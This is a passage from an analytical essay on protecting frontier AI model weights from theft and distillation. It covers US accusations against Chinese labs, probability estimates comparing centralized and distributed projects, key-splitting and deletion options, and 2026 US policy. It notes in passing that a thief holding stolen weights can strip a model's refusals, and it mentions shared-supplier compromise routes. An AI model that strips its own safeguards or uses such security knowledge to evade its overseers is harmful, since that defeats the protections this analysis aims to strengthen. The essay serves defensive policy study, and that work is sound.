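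None of the six immediately replied to Bloomberg's request for comment (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). Moonshot later declined to comment to the news agency AFP (The Straits Times, *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*). But China's commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that US companies use too, and the state-run Global Times complained that the advisory provided no evidence (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). American companies do seem to copy each other. OpenAI says Elon Musk admitted in court to training xAI's models on output from OpenAI's (Engadget, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*).

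The advisory names the models each company used, but it doesn't publish the records behind its claims. At least one detail is also hard to reconcile with the release dates. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) had reported that researchers said similar claims about K3 lacked evidence, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Still, the agencies may have evidence they can't publish, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar accusations based on their own records.

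### How much does distillation transfer?

The advisory says that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but doesn't estimate by how much. A billion tokens is only about four gigabytes of text. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion could not replace that training. They could help a lot with the later stages, where a modest number of good examples teaches a model to reason through a problem or use software tools. Most of the skills the advisory names are of this kind.

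The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained through distillation. Buying that data might not add much to the figure, since ten billion tokens at an assumed $25 per million would cost $250,000. DeepSeek would have saved more by not having to fund the research that the American developers had paid for.

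Kimi K3 is a rough test of how soon a rival can benefit from a new model. The agencies say that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June 2026 and Kimi K3 was out by late July, so Moonshot would have had only a few weeks to use the data. If the accusation is right, a rival can start benefiting within weeks. But AISI and CAISI found K3's hacking ability well below that of the newest frontier models, so Moonshot evidently didn't get everything.

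A company that distills several AI models and also does its own research could in principle overtake any of the models it learned from. The advisory says the Chinese companies try to copy the best features of several models, and they also do research of their own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that companies that distill American models "can never get ahead of us", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. That is more plausible for a company that only imitated one model, which would struggle to surpass it.

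Developers can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities and looking for accounts that run around the clock. The agencies also suggest giving suspected copiers subtly altered answers, and Help Net Security mentions secretly switching them to weaker models. Honest customers suspected by mistake would get worse service. A developer could also keep its best model private, but would earn nothing from it.

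The weights still have value to a thief even if a model can be distilled. Someone distilling a public model can learn only from the answers it gives, and it refuses many dangerous requests. A thief who has the weights can remove those refusals. Distillation may therefore be enough for a company that wants a competitive coding assistant, but a military agency that wants the strongest hacking model would still have a reason to steal the weights.

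### When would a few months be decisive?

When capabilities spread this quickly, a lead of a few months may not justify a $1 billion operation, especially for a state with too few chips to run many copies of the model. For a commercial rival, distilling the model or hiring a few researchers would probably be cheaper and less risky.

A short lead matters much more if it gives a thief time to do something irreversible. For example, an attacker with the best hacking model could break into many networks before their owners fixed the flaws it found. Pilz and colleagues note that in zero-sum competition, even a small performance advantage can bring disproportionate rewards.

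AI that speeds up AI research could raise the stakes further. Dean expects a US lead of about six months to matter more at that stage, because whoever does research faster can use the extra progress to speed up further. If AI made research ten times faster, four months would contain as much progress as 40 months do now. Anyone who stole such a model would also gain the faster research. Companies without one might fall much further behind than four months, so today's open-weight lag is a poor guide to the lag when theft would matter most.

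In that situation, the short life of each model doesn't help the developer much. If the critical period lasts two years and losing any model during it would be disastrous, the developer has to protect every model throughout. A 95 per cent chance of doing so requires a theft rate of about 0.026 per year, a twelfth of the rate implied by the top level on Dean's scale.

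## Would a single central project be easier to secure?

A country that has to protect every frontier model through a critical period has good reason to want fewer of them. Some people therefore propose a centralized project, in which one organization, usually backed by a state, does all frontier AI development for a country or alliance. But such a project would probably attract more spies than any company does now, and it might have to keep its secrets for decades.

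### What would change if the projects merged?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine this question in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a Forethought research note published in 2024 and updated in March 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and "Western" mostly means American. Centralizing could mean merging all the Western projects or shutting down all but the leader.

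A merger would leave fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. The merged project would have more money than any one company, and would probably work closely enough with the US government to use its best security. Hadshar and Davidson think the weights would be safer if nothing else changed.

But a merger would also show rivals how much the United States cared about AI. China might conclude that AGI mattered more than anything else and that the United States was trying to dominate, so it might start trying to steal the weights sooner and try harder. An early attack would leave defenders less time to prepare. One reader objected that an early theft would do less harm, since the thief would get a weaker model. The paper accepts this, but says strong security may not be in place before models become dangerous, with or without a merger.

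The merged project could also be very large. Merging leaves fewer separate security systems, but the attack surface also grows with the number of people and buildings. In reply to a reader's question, the authors compared three companies of 100 people with a central project of 1,000. If each person had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 26 per cent across the three companies and 63 per cent in the central project. The 0.1 per cent is invented, and the calculation covers only people who can reach the weights. The reader thought it fairer to hold total resources fixed, in which case a merger leaves one set of software to check instead of three. Holding resources fixed is a better test of the effect of merging alone, but a government that merged its AI companies to beat China would probably hire more people too.

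Another reader objected that the analysis should compare projects at the same level of capability, not on the same date. A merged project with more computing power might reach a dangerous capability sooner, leaving its defenders less time to prepare. It might also get there later, because of bureaucracy and the loss of competition. The tentative reply was that a central project would be a more tempting target even at equal capability, because of what its existence would suggest about American intentions.

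Forethought concludes that it's unclear whether merging AI projects into one would reduce the chance of theft. The weights would be harder to steal, but attackers would have a stronger motive, and Forethought doesn't know which effect is larger. It thinks a merger is more likely to keep weights from criminals and smaller states than from China, which has the skill to attempt a difficult theft and the strongest motive. Forethought weighs any security gain against the power a single project would hold, and leans against centralizing mainly because of that power.

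### One project or three

Suppose each of three companies has a 10 per cent chance per year of losing its weights, independently of the others. The chance that at least one loses them in a year is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. A single project with the same defences and attackers has a 10 per cent chance. Over five years, the chance of no theft is 21 per cent with three companies and 59 per cent with one project.

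The comparison changes if merging also changes the theft rate:

| Theft rate of the single project, compared with one of the three companies | Chance of a theft within a year | Chance of no theft in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 5% | 77% |
| The same | 10% | 59% |
| Double | 19% | 35% |
| Triple | 27% | 21% |
| Five times | 41% | 7% |

The advantage disappears if merging triples the theft rate, which is quite possible. RAND thinks even a leading cyber power can run only a handful of top-priority operations a year. If such a state aims one operation a year at each of three companies, a merger lets it aim all three operations at the merged project. With a 10 per cent chance of success per operation, the yearly chance that at least one succeeds is 27 per cent either way. Against this kind of attacker, merging lowers the risk only if each operation becomes less likely to succeed. If better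 security halved the chance per operation to 5 per cent, the yearly risk would fall to 14 per cent.

Several readers of the analysis thought it understated the risk of having several projects. One argued that a group of projects is only as secure as its weakest member. If two companies each have a 5 per cent yearly chance of theft and a third has a 20 per cent chance, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 28 per cent, and the third company accounts for about two-thirds of the expected thefts. An attacker who can choose among them will raise the risk further by concentrating on the weakest. The same reader added that more people can leak a capability when more projects have it.

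The authors replied that several projects need only be secure enough given the risks, not as secure as a single project. They expected that the US government could bring two to five projects up to SL4 and perhaps SL5. In the example, raising the weakest company to the standard of the other two would halve the yearly chance of a theft, from 28 to 14 per cent, but a single project at the same standard would have a 5 per cent chance.

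So the reply works only if the government can achieve a stricter standard at each site. If the country will accept a 10 per cent chance of any theft over two years, a single project can run that whole risk, while each of three projects must keep its own risk below about 3.5 per cent. Neither side offers evidence on whether the government could achieve this. The weakest-link objection also assumes that all thefts are equally bad. If the least secure company is a year behind the leader, a rival state gains less by stealing its weights, though a terrorist group might still get everything it wanted.

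### Shared suppliers

Real projects aren't independent. They buy chips from the same manufacturers, run much of the same third-party software and hire from the same small pool of engineers. An attacker who compromised a common supplier could reach all of them, as the SolarWinds attackers reached thousands of organizations through one company's updates.

Suppose each company's yearly chance of theft is still 10 per cent, but half of the underlying theft rate comes from causes that affect all three at once. The chance of at least one theft then falls from 27 per cent to 19, because some thefts that would have happened separately now happen together. If every cause were shared, the chance would be 10 per cent, the same as for a single project. A merger therefore reduces the chance of a theft by less when the companies share more of the causes.

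Shared causes also make it much more likely that all three companies lose their weights in the same year. The chance is 0.1 per cent if the risks are independent and about 5 per cent if half the rate is shared. This increase hardly matters if one stolen model is enough to cause a disaster, but it matters a lot to a government that hopes to recover from a theft by relying on another company's lead.

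A common government standard would have a similar effect. It would improve the weakest company's defences, but it would also encourage companies to buy the same approved equipment, so a flaw in an approved data diode would expose every company that had installed it. Requiring different equipment at each site would reduce this risk, but there would be more designs to check.

### Plans that need secrecy for decades

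A rising theft rate hurts plans most when they depend on keeping the same weights for a long time. The table compares two cases in which the theft rate starts at 1 per cent per year, far lower than any rate the public evidence supports for AI companies today.

| Time the weights must stay safe | Theft rate stays at 1% per year | Theft rate doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 98% | 97% |
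| 5 years | 95% | 87% |
| 10 years | 90% | 41% |
| 20 years | 82% | Almost 0% |

The argument about decline hardly matters for a two-year plan, which depends mainly on how good the defences are now, but over twenty years the trend matters more than the starting point.

One such plan is a long pause in AI development. If the world stopped after companies had built a dangerous model, someone would have to protect its weights until the pause ended. Keeping them safe for 20 years with 90 per cent probability requires an average theft rate of no more than about 0.5 per cent per year. Even the record of nuclear weapons is too short to demonstrate that much security, since it shows only that their theft rate is below about 0.8 per cent per year. A pause might also make theft more tempting, since a stolen model would let a country resume ahead of everyone else. But it might slow the growth in attackers'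 skill, because their best hacking models would stop improving.

A national monopoly is harder to protect than a paused model because the monopolist has to use its weights to benefit from being ahead, so it can't lock them in a vault for a decade. It also has to protect each new model as it appears, and it loses the monopoly if a rival builds an equivalent without stealing anything. But unlike the guardians of a paused model, the monopolist can recover some of its lead after a theft if it keeps improving faster than its rivals.

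A multinational project would have more governments, sites and staff to protect. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for "bridge powers", countries that have AI talent and computing power but too little to compete alone with the United States or China. It would have a few core facilities, fewer than one per member state, and could spread some computing across members' data centres. Members would regularly share research findings.

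Concentrating staff in a few places helps security, but distributed training and shared research weaken it. Sites that train together must exchange files as large as the weights, and each member government would have to trust the others to vet their people. Abecassis and colleagues leave it to the founding members to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. Running them centrally would require the fewest copies, which could limit the damage to security.

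This project would also lose less from a theft than a monopoly would. Its main purpose is to guarantee that members can use advanced AI without depending on a foreign supplier, and they could still do that if China had a copy of the weights. Secrecy would matter mostly for models that could help someone build weapons.

### Could the weights be stored, deleted or shared?

Weights that nobody is using can stay on disconnected drives in a guarded building. This removes most of the risk from hacking, and whoever guards them no longer has to let any data out. The remaining risks are mostly theft by insiders, seizure by force, and copies made before the weights went into storage.

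Encryption can protect stored weights against a corrupt guardian. The owner encrypts the file and splits the key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild the key, while two reveal nothing. If each share had an independent 10 per cent chance of being stolen over ten years, a thief would have about a 0.9 per cent chance of getting at least three. The thief would also need the encrypted file. Once the guardians rebuild the key to run the model, the weights face the usual risks again.

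Storing weights securely for decades also requires encryption that lasts that long. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #197* that eight large technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the US government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Owners can re-encrypt their stored weights with newer methods, but they can't re-encrypt copies that spies have already taken.

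Deleting every copy of a model is safer, because nobody can steal it afterwards and the survival probability stops falling. If a developer faced a 10 per cent yearly chance of theft and deleted its weights after one year, there would be a 90 per cent chance that nobody ever stole them. But the developer would give up a model that cost billions of dollars, and anyone who still knew the methods could train another, more cheaply each year. Because nobody can prove that no hidden copy exists, countries that agreed to delete their weights would also have to trust each other to do it. Deletion is therefore probably more useful for retiring a company's old models than for settling a conflict between states.

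Sharing the weights among states could remove the most capable thieves, because a state that already has a copy has no need to steal one. But it also creates more places to steal from. If ten states each had a copy and each faced a 1 per cent yearly chance of theft by an outsider, the chance that no copy leaked in ten years would be 37 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for one copy. States could instead hold shares of a key to a single copy, so that several of them would have to agree each time the model was used. If the key required three of five shares, for example, three states could use the model over the objections of the other two.

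### Does better security encourage racing?

Strong security could push both countries to move faster, because it makes winning an AI race more valuable and losing more damaging. If China can steal an American model soon after it is finished, the United States gains only a short lead, and China loses little by being behind. A rival that can no longer rely on theft might also invest more in its own project or try to sabotage the leader's.

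Forethought expects the opposite effect to be stronger. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead, and there is a 50 per cent chance that China will steal the model as soon as it is ready. The expected lead is six months. If better security cuts the chance of theft to 10 per cent, the expected lead rises to almost 11 months, and the United States can spend more of that time on safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reasons the same way. He wants to protect weights and restrict chip exports partly so that American companies can develop their models more carefully.

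Both effects could happen at once, with the leader getting more room to slow down and the follower getting a stronger reason to hurry. The leader also might not use a larger lead for safety. A government that justified a central project as a way to beat China might find it politically difficult to slow the project down when it was ahead. Weights still need good protection, because easy theft would also put dangerous models in the hands of criminals. But a security programme might work better alongside an agreement about how both sides will use the time.

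### What to do if defence is failing

People who agree that companies are losing the contest with state attackers still draw very different conclusions from it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) calls for locking down AI development with help from the state, and predicts that it will end up in a government project. Researchers would need clearances and would work in secure rooms, and data centres would be protected like military bases. The best argument for this is that only a government can supply intelligence about foreign spies, serious vetting and armed guards. Most respondents to the 2024 workshop poll also thought that reaching SL5 would take government help and legal pressure. The main objection is that a government could supply all these things to several companies without creating a target that its rivals would do almost anything to penetrate. If the theft rate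 keeps rising whatever the defender does, a central project would only delay the loss of the weights.

Forethought prefers holding several developers to one government security standard over merging them into a single project. This keeps competition and avoids the disruption of a merger, and companies that stand to earn huge revenues would have a strong incentive to meet even an expensive standard if the law required it. The main weakness is that every company has to meet the standard in practice. One company that meets it only on paper could cancel out the efforts of the rest, and the government has to divide a limited number of counterintelligence officers among them all.

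*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence. It argues that any state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by hacking or even by bombing its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Its attraction is that stability doesn't require anyone to keep a secret from a superpower for long. Some spying even helps, because a state can only deter projects it knows about. But a state may not notice a rival's progress in time or know when to act, and sabotage could start a war. Threats also do little to deter terrorists or unidentified thieves, so the paper still recommends strong security to keep weights away from non-state groups.

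Mark Zuckerberg drew a more radical conclusion in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), which argued for releasing models openly. He wrote that America's adversaries are good at espionage and that most technology companies do little to stop them from stealing a model that fits on a thumb drive. Keeping models closed would therefore leave them with a few large companies and foreign rivals, while start-ups and universities went without. This argument is reasonable for ordinary models that rivals will soon match anyway, but much weaker for dangerous ones. A state that steals weights has reasons to keep them to itself, whereas publication makes them available to every criminal group too. Publication also makes it certain that adversaries can get the weights, when theft was only a risk. In July 2025, Zuckerberg himself wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open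 source".

AI companies want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes granting it if they release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Developers could then concentrate their defences on the models that most need secrecy. The institute admits that few models may be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

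The remaining option is to delay development until the defences are ready. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends on what developers and governments choose to do. His company, Anthropic, has tried a small delay of at least six weeks. It moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next frontier model from November to January to improve the protection of its weights and the model's alignment, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company had also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

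A short delay helps mainly if it lets the developer finish specific security work. In the earlier example, a developer with a theft rate of 0.62 per year had a 21 per cent chance of keeping its weights for the two and a half years until SL5 was ready. Creating the weights six weeks later raises that chance to 23 per cent if nothing else changes, and to 48 per cent if the developer also uses those weeks to halve its theft rate.

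One objection to delay is that rivals may not wait. Amodei wants legislation that would let regulators block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain thresholds without matching safeguards, which would bind American competitors but not Chinese ones. He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, thinks slowing down isn't enough and wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. An effective ban would avoid the problem of securing the weights, because the models wouldn't be built, but it would need the cooperation of every country able to build them.

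### What is the US government doing?

In late 2026, the US government became more involved in frontier AI but did not move towards a central project. Its main agreements with developers are voluntary, and Congress is considering several bills that would go further.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework under which developers can give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order rules out using the framework to impose licences, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The government's influence may be stronger in practice. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Controlling who can use the models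 does not change where the weights are kept.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. They promised internal controls, a team to check them and an outside auditor. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), many of the controls concern what models do, such as hacking into other systems, rather than theft of the models. On 3 December, the companies agreed to appoint the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could still find weaknesses that would help a thief, but the commitments don't require a company to reach any particular RAND level.

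Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days to produce a report, and will reportedly consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches (see Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In November, the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate prosecutions and prevent misuse of AI by foreign states and criminals (see Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). Prosecution may deter an American engineer from selling secrets, but it does little to deter an intelligence officer in another country.

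S. 5601, introduced in the Senate on 29 September, is the bill that deals most directly with weight theft. It would cover companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. They would have to report how they vet staff, control access, secure their suppliers and prevent the theft of weights, and recertify this information at least every 90 days. They would also have to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about anything that posed an acute national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

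Under these reporting rules, each company would regularly report to the Pentagon on the same subjects, so the Pentagon could judge much better whether defences are improving. The rules wouldn't require companies to reach a set level of security. Which companies they covered would depend on who sells to the Pentagon. Anthropic, which is in a dispute with the department over military use of its models, was not part of the agreements that the Pentagon announced with eight companies in May.

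A House bill, the American AI Security Act, would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, so that it could check for dangerous cyber or weapons capabilities. Depending on how developers provided that access, it could bring useful expertise or create another place from which weights could leak. A second House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have NIST write voluntary standards against distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. One of its sponsors, Rep. George Whitesides, said that each month of keeping China from stealing American progress is a month gained to build safeguards. By that argument, keeping weights secret is useful even if they eventually leak.

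Illinois has already gone further than these federal proposals. According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will, from 1 January 2027, require large frontier developers to protect model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access. This is an example of securing several developers by law, but a state government can't supply the intelligence or vetting needed to defend against foreign spies.

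Calls to centralize have come mostly from outside the government, and for reasons other than security. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving such a dangerous technology in the hands of a few very rich men. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies to such arguments by pointing out that people have called for sweeping political control after every major technological revolution. A change of ownership would by itself do little to protect the weights, because a nationalized company with the same buildings, staff and software would be as easy to steal from as before.
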